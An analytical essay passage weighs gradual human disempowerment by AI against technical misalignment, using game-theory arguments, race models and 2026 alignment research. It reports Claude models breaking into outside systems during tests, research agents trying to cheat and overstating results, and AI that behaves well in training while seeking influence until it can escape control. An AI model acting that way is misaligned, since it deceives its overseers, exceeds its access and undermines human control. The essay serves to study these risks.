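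Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, also thought that Critch's story showed ordinary misalignment. Kosoy accepted that AI systems loyal to different users could leave all of them worse off, but argued that people with aligned AI could ask it to solve that problem too. Even uncooperative systems would have a reason to redesign themselves to cooperate, as long as each saw some chance that its rivals would do the same. Kosoy added that aligned systems might need a big head start on unaligned ones, because safety could make them less competitive.

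### Stealing a winning strategy

These replies rest on an idea from game theory that the mathematician John Nash used to analyse Hex, a board game that can't end in a draw. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, which never does harm in Hex, and then use the same strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

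Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" applies similar reasoning to AI. For any strategy that an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the future, people with aligned AI could use a similar one. If people start with 99% of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99% of the influence.

People might keep less than that because they also want to enjoy their wealth. Suppose an unaligned AI has 1% of resources and invests all of it in future influence, while people invest only a tenth of their 99%. The AI's share of the total investment is

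1 ÷ (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%

People lose some influence but keep most of it. A permanent difference in saving would do more harm, though slowly. Suppose that everyone earns the same return, and that the world as a whole reinvests 99% of its income while one group reinvests 95%. By the time the world economy has grown 10,000-fold, the group's wealth has grown by a factor of

10,000^(95/99) ≈ 6,900

The group has kept 69% of its original share. Christiano guessed about half, so the arithmetic supports his argument more strongly than he thought.

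However, the assumption doesn't cover how people divide their 99% among themselves, and people without assets can't invest. People also can't copy every strategy. For example, an AI that doesn't need to eat or breathe could threaten to poison the air and crops, but people couldn't credibly make the same threat.

### Asking the AI what will happen

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, revived the objection in 2025 in response to Kulveit and colleagues. Greenblatt assumes that developers can align each AI system with the people it serves at little extra cost. People could then ask the AI what would happen under different ways of running a company or a government, and they would avoid any that it predicted would leave everyone powerless. Rivals wouldn't have to cooperate for this to work. Shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their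 own power, and Greenblatt thinks this motive is enough for at least some people to stay in control.

This future could still be grim. Greenblatt accepts that a few people might seize power, that wealth might be extremely unequal and that industry might destroy most of the natural world. Keeping everyone alive would at least be cheap. Greenblatt estimates that feeding humanity would cost around 1% of world output. That is roughly $140 per person a year, enough for basic staples at best, but the percentage would shrink as the economy grew. The objection therefore disputes only that everyone would lose control, not that power could become dangerously concentrated.

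Suppose one of the two insurers, which earn 10 each if both keep human review of claims and 7 each if both drop it, has an honest and obedient AI adviser. The adviser warns that the companies are racing to drop review and that both will earn less as a result. A binding agreement to keep it would be worth 3 a year to each company, so they should be willing to pay for auditors to enforce it. The adviser could draft the contract, or a law that both companies would support. If so, Greenblatt is right and the warning solves the problem.

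### Whose adviser is it?

The adviser works for the insurer, not its customers. If both insurers gained by dropping review, the adviser would have no reason to warn anyone. Better alignment would make it more helpful to the company in lobbying against a law that required review.

In reply to Greenblatt, Kulveit argued that companies and states, which develop and deploy most AI, serve people less well than they seem to. Kulveit also doubts that their leaders direct them, arguing that a chief executive or prime minister gets money and status in exchange for serving the institution, often without noticing. Kulveit imagined asking a wise, law-abiding AI about disempowerment. The AI confirms the danger and recommends massive reform of the government, but says it can't help to destabilise it and offers mental health advice instead.

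One of Kulveit's coauthors described a government whose factions can't agree on what its AI should care about. Some want world peace and others put the national interest first. The AI gets muddled instructions that the factions keep trying to edit, and it ends up promoting the growth of one power structure at everyone else's expense. Greenblatt agreed that aligning AI to a target like this could be catastrophic for humanity.

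That concession is important because it means the objection works only if AI serves people rather than institutions. Greenblatt answers that powerful people would ask for advice before the organisations they run had deluded them. This is plausible for the insurer's board, but it doesn't help a policyholder whose claim the company has wrongly refused. Kulveit's reply is therefore a good reason to think that economies and states could stop serving most people despite aligned AI, but a weaker reason to think that nobody would remain in control.

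### Races that a warning doesn't stop

Even after the adviser's warning, the insurer still earns more by dropping review if its rival refuses an agreement. Two companies in one country could probably reach an agreement if competition law allowed it, but it would be much harder for hundreds of companies in countries that don't enforce one another's contracts.

David Krueger, another coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment*, used a simple model to argue that such races remove people from power. Two teams compete for a week, and only the more powerful one survives. One team asks its AI for as much power as possible, while the other asks for as much as possible with its people still in charge. Krueger expects the first team to win and its people to lose control.

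Greenblatt replied that the condition costs almost nothing if alignment is solved. The second team's AI can seek power in exactly the same way and still let its people decide what to do with it. If alignment isn't solved, the careful team has to spend time on it. In Greenblatt's example, the careful team starts anywhere between 3 months behind and 3 months ahead, with every position equally likely. It spends a month on alignment, which works half the time. It wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, so its chance of winning with its people in charge is

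(3 − 1) ÷ 6 × 1/2 = 1/6

If alignment did not set the team back, the chance would be 1/2. The loss is serious, but the team suffers it only once, and a technical problem causes it.

Krueger expects human control to remain a disadvantage, because people need hours or weeks for decisions that AI can make in seconds. An ongoing disadvantage matters much more than a one-time loss. Suppose two economies both double every year. If one of them loses 10% of its output once, it stays 10% behind. If human control instead slows its growth from 100% to 90% a year, it will be half the size of its rival in under 14 years.

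Greenblatt's argument is stronger if the AI is truly aligned, because owners can decide how to spend the profits without approving each decision. But his argument covers only owners, not human reviewers, officials or soldiers. If institutions serve people partly because those workers can refuse orders, society loses that protection when AI replaces them, even if every owner keeps control.

Carl Shulman, who also took part in the 2021 debate, thought a few governments could stop a race that threatened everyone. He expected honest AI advisers to tell the leaders of the US and China that the race was about to kill them too. Both countries have avoided nuclear war for similar reasons. Critch was less hopeful and put the chance that competing cultures would race to human extinction this century at 10% or more.

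Another participant objected that loyal AI advisers might be bad at the job. Leaders might trust AI with military decisions because it did well at other tasks, and its threats could start a war that neither side wanted. Shulman replied that AI with so much responsibility ought to be able to forecast that danger. His reply is reasonable for a nuclear war, which threatens leaders' own lives, but it is weaker for harms that don't, such as those caused when an insurer stops reviewing claims.

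### Advice that people don't want

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, proposed a half-serious "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI that satisfies people's preferences won't create wisdom they lack. The insurer's chief executive may want the company to do well in ten years, but also want this year's bonus and no arguments with the board. An obedient AI adviser will drop the subject if the executive tells it to.

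Byrnes thinks Christiano is wrong to treat an unhappy outcome as proof of misalignment. People want conflicting things, so an AI can follow their wishes as well as possible and still leave someone miserable. Großmann likewise argues that one has to decide what an AI should do before seeing the results. Otherwise people can call any harm "unintended" afterwards and blame every failure on misalignment. For example, if an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, it might have done exactly what its users wanted. Harm from language models decades later wouldn't show that the AI had been misaligned.

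Developers could train AI to favour the wants people would endorse after reflection. The adviser would then keep raising the subject until the chief executive listened. But Byrnes points out that such an AI would steer its users towards wisdom, so they would no longer be fully in control, and that its developers would have to get its idea of wisdom right the first time.

Kulveit worries that if a person's values contradict one another, an AI that keeps refining them could reach almost any conclusion, including a terrible one, even if it reflects carefully. A manager who feels loyal to both staff and shareholders might side with either, depending on which arguments the AI raised first. Kulveit admits that current models already do a lot of this refining, and that the results are sometimes surprisingly sane.

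One answer to Byrnes is that people who ignore good advice will lose influence to people who take it, so humanity as a whole will keep its influence. That may be true of wealth, but it doesn't work for agreements. Byrnes gives the example of a treaty to stop a race to cut oversight of AI. If half the decision-makers let their AI assistants negotiate one and the other half refuse to take part, the race continues. This seems the hardest reply for Greenblatt to answer, because the problem remains even if every AI is aligned at no extra cost. How much it matters depends on how often people reject good advice. Many patients take unwelcome advice from doctors, though usually about a danger to themselves.

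### A riskier successor

Krueger also imagines an obedient AI offering to build its own replacement. The AI honestly reports that the new system has only a 90% chance of being aligned, but that if it is aligned, it will beat the competition. Krueger thinks people would often accept the offer.

Suppose the insurer's adviser makes this offer when the company has a 40% chance of surviving without the new system. If the owners think a rogue AI is no worse for them than bankruptcy, a 90% chance that the new system is aligned looks much better to them than a 40% chance of survival, even though everyone else bears the added danger. If seven generations of AI each took the same gamble, the chance that all of them were aligned would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

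The adviser did nothing wrong by its owner's standards. So alignment can hold today and fail later because of choices people make under pressure, and developers may have to solve alignment again for each generation of AI. But the harm in this case comes from a misaligned successor, so Krueger's example is better evidence that competition can undo technical alignment than that societies would go wrong while AI remained aligned.

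### When both failures are the same

Christiano's own account of how AI could go wrong, *What failure looks like* (2019), is surprisingly similar to gradual disempowerment. It begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaign can use trial and error to find out what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help him work out whether she would bring about the society he wants. Christiano expects AI to make people much better at the first kind of task, so organisations will rely more and more on measurable proxies for what they care about.

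For a while, the proxies work. Then police forces find that they can reduce complaints by suppressing them, and make people feel safe by hiding failures. Investors in ever more profitable companies try to use their money to change the world, but their advisers only manipulate them into thinking they have had an effect. People notice some of these problems and choose better proxies, until the system becomes too complex for them to understand. Countries that slow down fall behind. People do get richer for some time, so even experts disagree about whether anything is wrong.

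*What failure looks like* then adds a more sudden danger. Training may produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would do well in training because good performance gains them influence, and they would keep behaving well until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. A war or a natural disaster might then set off such a failure.

In Christiano's account, the social and technical failures are the same event. Investors lose control of the economy because their AI pursues a proxy. He attributes both dangers to a failure to solve "intent alignment", which means getting AI to try to do what its users want. If he is right, disempowerment can't come long before or after the technical failure.

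But people also choose proxies themselves. Suppose the insurer's managers get a bonus for reducing complaints and tell their AI adviser to make the complaints form hard to find. The adviser does what they intended, so better training would help the customers only if it made the adviser less obedient.

How much alignment would prevent depends on how it is defined. If AI only has to follow its users' instructions, developers may achieve alignment fairly soon, but institutions can still drift away from human interests. If AI has to protect its users' long-term interests and their ability to steer those institutions, far less can go wrong, but alignment is much harder to achieve. An argument that alignment will both come early and prevent disempowerment must use the same definition for both claims.

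### Groups of aligned agents

Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems is not necessarily aligned. It cites a study in which Shen and colleagues built organisations out of models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic uses for Claude. The organisations met business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethics. In another study it cites, by De Marzo and colleagues, pressure to conform drove groups of agents towards the opposite of the position that each agent held by default.

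Großmann acknowledges that these studies define alignment differently, and that none established that its agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The studies are good evidence that today's safety training doesn't guarantee good behaviour in groups, but they don't refute Greenblatt, who assumes much better alignment than today's.

Another of Großmann's examples doesn't depend on any flaw in the AI. Public bodies cope with applications and comments partly because these take effort to write. If AI lets anyone send hundreds, the volume can overwhelm these bodies even though every user gets what they asked for. The harm is real, but the bodies could limit submissions or charge a small fee. Großmann's conclusion that societies should invest in resilience without waiting for alignment is sensible whether or not aligned AI would prevent the worst outcomes.

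In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that developers usually train and test an AI model as if the world would stay the same whatever the model did. After release, however, people, institutions and other AI systems respond to the model and change the conditions it was trained for.

They imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI booking services make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing software raises prices to match the apparent demand. Hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants, even though every system has done its job.

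Trivedi and colleagues doubt that even a very clever AI could predict all this, because its own release creates situations that no past data covers, people change their behaviour when they know about a forecast, and the possible combinations of responses are too many to calculate. Even a correct forecast wouldn't give the people affected a say in the decision. They also reject the idea that markets will reward cooperative AI automatically. Competition favours cooperation when the same partners meet repeatedly and can punish cheats, but AI agents may be anonymous, or their owners may retrain them and release them under another name.

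The paper offers an argument with examples rather than a new experiment. It weakens the hope that an adviser could foresee every consequence of its own advice, especially if all its client's rivals had similar advisers. But the insurer's adviser doesn't need to foresee everything to recognise a race, and a deposit on each booking would probably end the trouble in San Francisco. The paper's most useful proposal is to test AI among participants who adapt to it, which might reveal such problems before release.

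### Aligning institutions too

Edelman, Duvenaud and colleagues propose "full-stack alignment", which means aligning AI systems and institutions at the same time. They think institutions often fail because people have no good way to express what they collectively want. For example, political pressure makes schools focus on test scores, so parents and voters compare schools by their scores. Policy debates are then about how to raise scores, and nobody mentions that the goal was to educate creative or well-rounded citizens.

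In one method they describe, an AI model interviews people to find out what they value. Participants were asked how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who was considering an abortion, and what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, such as whether it was kind or supportive. A simple survey might have collected slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice" instead. Edelman and colleagues want to use the richer descriptions that come from interviews like these in AI assistants, markets, regulation and negotiations between AI agents.

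The insurer's customers might use such a method to say they want their case heard by a person who can change the decision. This would give the company and its regulator better information than a count of complaints. But the interviews show only that one can ask people better questions. A company under competitive pressure may still ignore the answers if acting on them costs money.

AI advisers are a similarly limited remedy, and their effect depends largely on who has them. If only the insurer has a good adviser, its customers are worse off than before. If customers, unions and regulators had equally good ones, they could discover harm sooner and bargain better. But their advisers would need access to the insurer's records, and a union's adviser couldn't make strikes effective again once the company no longer needed its workers. The market also might not supply advisers that tell people hard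 truths, since Claude's users rated conversations highly even when the users seemed to have acted on false beliefs.

The law could require AI advisers to give some warnings to regulators as well as to the company. In Britain, auditors of banks and insurers already have to report certain serious problems to the regulator. An AI adviser with the same duty would sometimes have to act against its owner's wishes. Regulators would then hear about dangerous races earlier, unless companies stopped asking their advisers about them.

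## Which would come first

Premise 5 matters most in its stronger form, that social change locks in before anyone solves technical alignment. A simple model shows what determines which happens first.

### A race between events

Suppose that lock-in is equally likely to happen in any year and takes 20 years on average, while a technical solution takes 10. Each event's yearly rate is 1 divided by its average time, and the chance that lock-in comes first is its share of the combined rate:

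(1/20) ÷ (1/20 + 1/10) = 1/3

Lock-in takes longer on average than solving alignment, but by chance it sometimes happens first. If competition slows alignment work so much that a solution takes as long as lock-in, 20 years on average, the chance that lock-in comes first rises to 1/2.

A technical catastrophe, in which AI systems escape human control and do enormous harm, could come before either. If it takes 40 years on average and a solution takes 10 again, the chance that lock-in comes first is

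(1/20) ÷ (1/20 + 1/10 + 1/40) ≈ 0.29

The solution then comes first with a probability of about 0.57, and the catastrophe with 0.14.

These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured any of the three rates. The model also assumes that the events are independent and that their yearly chances stay constant, although AI keeps getting more capable. It treats lock-in as a single event, when it probably builds up in steps. If lock-in needs two steps that take 10 years each on average, the chance that it comes first in the two-event race falls from 1/3 to 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, because both steps have to happen before the solution does.

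If faster AI progress doubles all the rates, everything happens in half the time, but each event's chance of coming first stays the same. News that AI is advancing faster than expected is therefore relevant to premise 5 only if the faster progress speeds up one event more than the others.

### Alignment research in 2026

Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to be severely and pervasively misaligned without its knowledge. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models couldn't yet do enough damage. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently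 ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed it. Its reasoning still matters for the order of events. A judgement that AI is safe because it is weak stops holding as AI gets stronger, so it is little evidence of how close a solution to alignment is.

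Finding out what models have done is hard too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the models connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, which had gone unnoticed since January, in a batch that the first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

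Automated research produced an encouraging result in 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable failures, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents also tried to cheat 2.4% of the time, according to Four Signals' *Anthropic's Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026).

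An AI agent can make quick progress on a measurable failure by trying hundreds of ideas and keeping whatever lowers the score. Much of alignment research has no such score, so someone has to judge which ideas are worth trying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests this judgement by having models pick the better of two safety proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would do at least as well about 4% of the time, and this was the best of several models, so it may have had hardly any skill. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

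Alignment research is therefore getting faster at the parts people can already specify. Researchers most need help with the other parts, because a model that hides its goals won't score badly on a known test.

### Whether alignment can stay solved

The race model assumes that alignment can be solved once and for all, which some researchers doubt. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) recount in *Why They Disagree* that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Yampolskiy argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without bugs for a hundred years or more. Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern machine learning, expects developers to manage the danger step by step, with new countermeasures for each new problem. The two disagree about the danger, but neither describes a point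 at which alignment is solved and work on it can stop.

The weaker standard of reliable behaviour at an affordable cost avoids Yampolskiy's demand for perfection. Each new generation of systems still has to meet that standard, and somebody has to be able to check that it does. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI might try to undermine human control. Good scores may only mean that training taught a model to do well on the tests. Anthropic admitted something similar in a post quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. When the company calls a model safer than the last one, it means that the model scored better on tests "someone built".

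*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* examines whether AI's capability is growing faster than people's capacity to control it. This comparison has the advantage of not requiring a defined endpoint. But neither quantity has an agreed unit, and faster growth in capability isn't necessarily dangerous if the safeguards started with a large margin.

If solutions don't last, the race looks quite different. Keep the averages of 20 years for lock-in and 10 for a solution, but suppose that each solution works for only 5 years on average before more capable systems break it. Let p be the chance that lock-in happens at a time when alignment is unsolved. Either lock-in comes before the first solution, with a probability of 1/3, or the solution comes first (2/3), fails before lock-in (4/5), and the race starts again:

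p = 1/3 + 2/3 × 4/5 × p, so p ≈ 0.71

The chance has more than doubled, although the speeds of lock-in and alignment research haven't changed. With these numbers, how long solutions last matters more than whether the first one takes 10 years or 20. This may be the best argument for premise 5, because it doesn't assume that institutions change unusually fast.

### From assisting to deciding

Few technologies have spread as quickly as AI. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and about 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion. But user numbers are a poor measure of lock-in, since someone who asks a chatbot for recipes could easily stop.

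Revenue is a slightly better measure, because people pay for what they rely on. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. That pace may not have lasted. *Fortune* reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months, though the company says it is growing rapidly.

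Most of this use is assistance, which fits the survey in which most executives had seen no effect on jobs or productivity. Governments are adopting AI quickly too. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that 11 federal agencies had listed 1,110 uses of AI for 2024, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. Such a list counts each tool as one use, whether it summarises emails or helps decide who gets benefits.

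Premise 5 depends on how often AI makes decisions and how hard it would be for people to take over those decisions again. Simple software has made some decisions for years. A bank's fraud system blocks a card payment within seconds, and a clerk reviews the case only if the customer complains. But banks can still employ clerks to make these decisions, and customers can change banks. Formal titles can also make an AI's role seem larger than it is. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named a chatbot, Diella, minister for public procurement, but a presidential decree left Rama responsible for how it worked.

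AI companies are probably further along than any other employers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report published in November, found that the company's agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The typical researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents' work a day in October, according to an article about the report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The article also reports that OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power.

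So these teams would already find it hard to go back. But OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that people still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to release a system. Researchers also told OpenAI that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind its latest models. At Anthropic, Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, according to a list of criticisms from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If the employers who use AI most have handed over only about a quarter of one kind of work, lock-in across whole economies is probably not close. But that figure was presumably near zero a few years ago, so the shift could speed up.

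### How fast AI is speeding up its own development

Faster AI progress could bring forward all three events, but a technical catastrophe probably depends on it most directly. For 11 weeks in autumn 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on a combined index of tests (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and thought AI assistance was probably the main cause. It saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within a year.

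The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The tests also consist mostly of well-specified tasks. Staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, yet progress had only doubled, so either they were overestimating or something other than their work was holding progress back. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

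The change looks much smaller in OpenAI's own figures. Its leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of a similar index. That is only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the periods overlap and the methods differ.

Two tests of research skill from October 2026 also support different answers. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn had models design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 experts on each task, and models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen.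 GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the method.

The results are compatible if AI is now very good at choosing the next experiment within a known problem but still weak at finding a new approach. Skill at choosing experiments may be enough to keep progress fast for several years, but probably not to remove people from research altogether.

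Longer-range forecasts vary widely. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The panel answered before METR's study came out. If the experts assumed the old pace of progress, and a doubled pace spread to every developer and lasted, the 24 years of progress they expected would take 12, moving their date to 2038. But they may have already expected some acceleration, and nobody knows whether the faster pace will last.

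This milestone is close to what premise 2 requires, so the panel's dates suggest that full replacement of office and professional work is decades away. Lock-in could come earlier, because a government can become dependent on AI long before AI outperforms every lawyer and engineer.

### Four forecasts of the order

More data may not settle the dispute soon. Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down the arguments about AI in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. On extinction and similar risks, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what would happen and what would cause it, and rarely about present facts. For example, they disagreed about how fast AI capabilities would grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

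The table expresses four common views as average times in the race model. All the times are invented, and nobody who holds these views has proposed them.

| View | Lock-in | Solution | Catastrophe | Chance that each comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical failure comes first | 20 years | 10 years | 5 years | 14%, 29%, 57% |
| AI is a normal technology | 100 years | 20 years | 200 years | 15%, 77%, 8% |
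| Automated research solves alignment | 20 years | 4 years | 40 years | 15%, 77%, 8% |
| Institutions change first | 10 years | 30 years | 60 years | 67%, 22%, 11% |

**Technical failure comes first.** Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also quotes Christiano, who sees "a reasonable chance" that a disaster within six months will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow a government. If they are right, incidents should become much more serious before most offices and ministries have changed much, and gradual disempowerment would hardly have time to begin.

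METR's findings support part of this view, since they suggest that AI already speeds up AI research. But METR also reported that AI couldn't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, though it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Even among people who worry about extinction, only a minority predict a disaster within months, according to Mother Jones.

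**AI is a normal technology.** The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to use them are separate steps, each with its own delays. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half by 1920, and the largest gains came only after owners redesigned their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave time for regulation and for people to move into supervising AI. For them, the "solution" in the table would be ordinary safeguards around AI rather than perfectly aligned models.

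Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by people who have spent their careers on environmental disputes, similarly predicts that new risks will look more like old ones than either the alarmed or the dismissive admit.

This view fits the small effects on employment so far and the fact that people still hold most formal authority. It fits less well with how quickly programmers have handed work to agents, or with agents that break into other companies' systems. Slow change doesn't rule out gradual disempowerment, because a society that has more time to notice a change can still fail to act. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that if AI is a normal technology, dangers such as concentrated power and weaker democracy become more important than sudden catastrophes.

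**Automated research solves alignment.** OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, partly because it could work on alignment. If automated researchers found safeguards faster than institutions changed, premise 5 would be false. On this view, we should soon see them discover new kinds of misalignment beyond the failures people have already measured.

In the table, this view gives the same chances as the previous one because every average time is one-fifth as long. The first event comes after about 3 years instead of 15, which leaves much less time to correct a mistake.

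Automating research could speed up work on capabilities more than work on alignment, because alignment research may need more judgement. Suppose that an alignment project spends half its time on judgement and half on running experiments, and that agents make the experiments 10 times as fast. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the time it did before, so it is 1.8 times as fast. If judgement takes only a tenth of the time in capabilities research, because test scores do most of the judging, that work becomes 5.3 times as fast. In the original race, where a catastrophe takes 40 years on average and a solution 10, these speed-ups would lower the chance that a solution comes first from 57% to 50% and raise the chance that catastrophe does from 14% to 36%. This assumes that the average time to catastrophe shrinks by the same factor as capabilities research speeds up, which may be too pessimistic,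 but it shows how automated research could make both kinds of work faster and still make the outcome worse.

**Institutions change first.** This is premise 5. If it is right, we would expect a long period in which AI is useful, imperfect and never quite disastrous, while companies and ministries go from asking its advice to being unable to work without it. OpenAI's researchers already depend on their agents, which is an early sign of this. We would also expect important decisions to move to AI in many institutions at once, but there is little evidence of that yet.

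Of the four, this view seems to have the weakest direct evidence for its timing, since most institutions could still reverse course. It becomes much more plausible if alignment has to be solved repeatedly. The view could then hold even if institutions change more slowly than researchers find the first solution, as long as they keep changing during the periods when the latest systems have outgrown it.

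### How institutions speed up and slow down alignment work

The race model's assumption that the events are independent is wrong, because competition is changing the companies and governments that fund alignment research and decide how much time it gets.

Small technical failures could make both large failures and lock-in less likely if people respond to them. The amount of safety and alignment work that OpenAI recorded rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and the company attributes part of this rise to the hacking incident in July. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some training after their incidents to improve safety. In the two-event race, if responses to such incidents cut the average time to a solution from 10 years to 7, the chance that lock-in comes first falls from 33% to 26%.

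A slow loss of human influence does not cause as much alarm as a visible accident. Companies do not stop training runs because government officials no longer know how to draft a budget. Funding for alignment is therefore likely to follow visible accidents and go towards preventing the kinds of failure that cause them.

Competition can also slow the work by keeping evidence secret. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts to METR's report by arguing that the full details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster. That fear is reasonable, but researchers elsewhere can't check or build on evidence they haven't seen. METR also depends on companies for access. Anthropic offered one of the report's co-authors a job during the project. The co-author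 declined, and METR has since tightened its rules on such conflicts.

AI companies can also lose the people who do safety work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* recounts that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. A resignation may draw public attention to safety, but it also removes someone who understood the company's problems from the inside.

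Holding back a finished product gains some time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but waited until June to release them generally, while it built stronger protection against hacking. The wait probably used up much of a lead of several months. Delays of this length can prevent particular harms, but they are short compared with averages of 10 or 20 years.

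In September, Amodei called on the whole industry to improve AI more slowly so that safety could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, opposed it, The Indian Express reports. If a slowdown halved the rates of both lock-in and catastrophe in the original three-event race while alignment research continued at full speed, the chance that a solution comes first would rise from 57% to 73%, and the chance that lock-in comes first would fall from 29% to 18%.

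But some alignment research needs the most capable models, because weaker ones may not show the behaviour researchers want to study. If the slowdown also halved the pace of alignment work, the chances of either coming first wouldn't change. Legislatures and courts would still have twice as long to act, but that would matter only if they used the time to keep decisions reversible.
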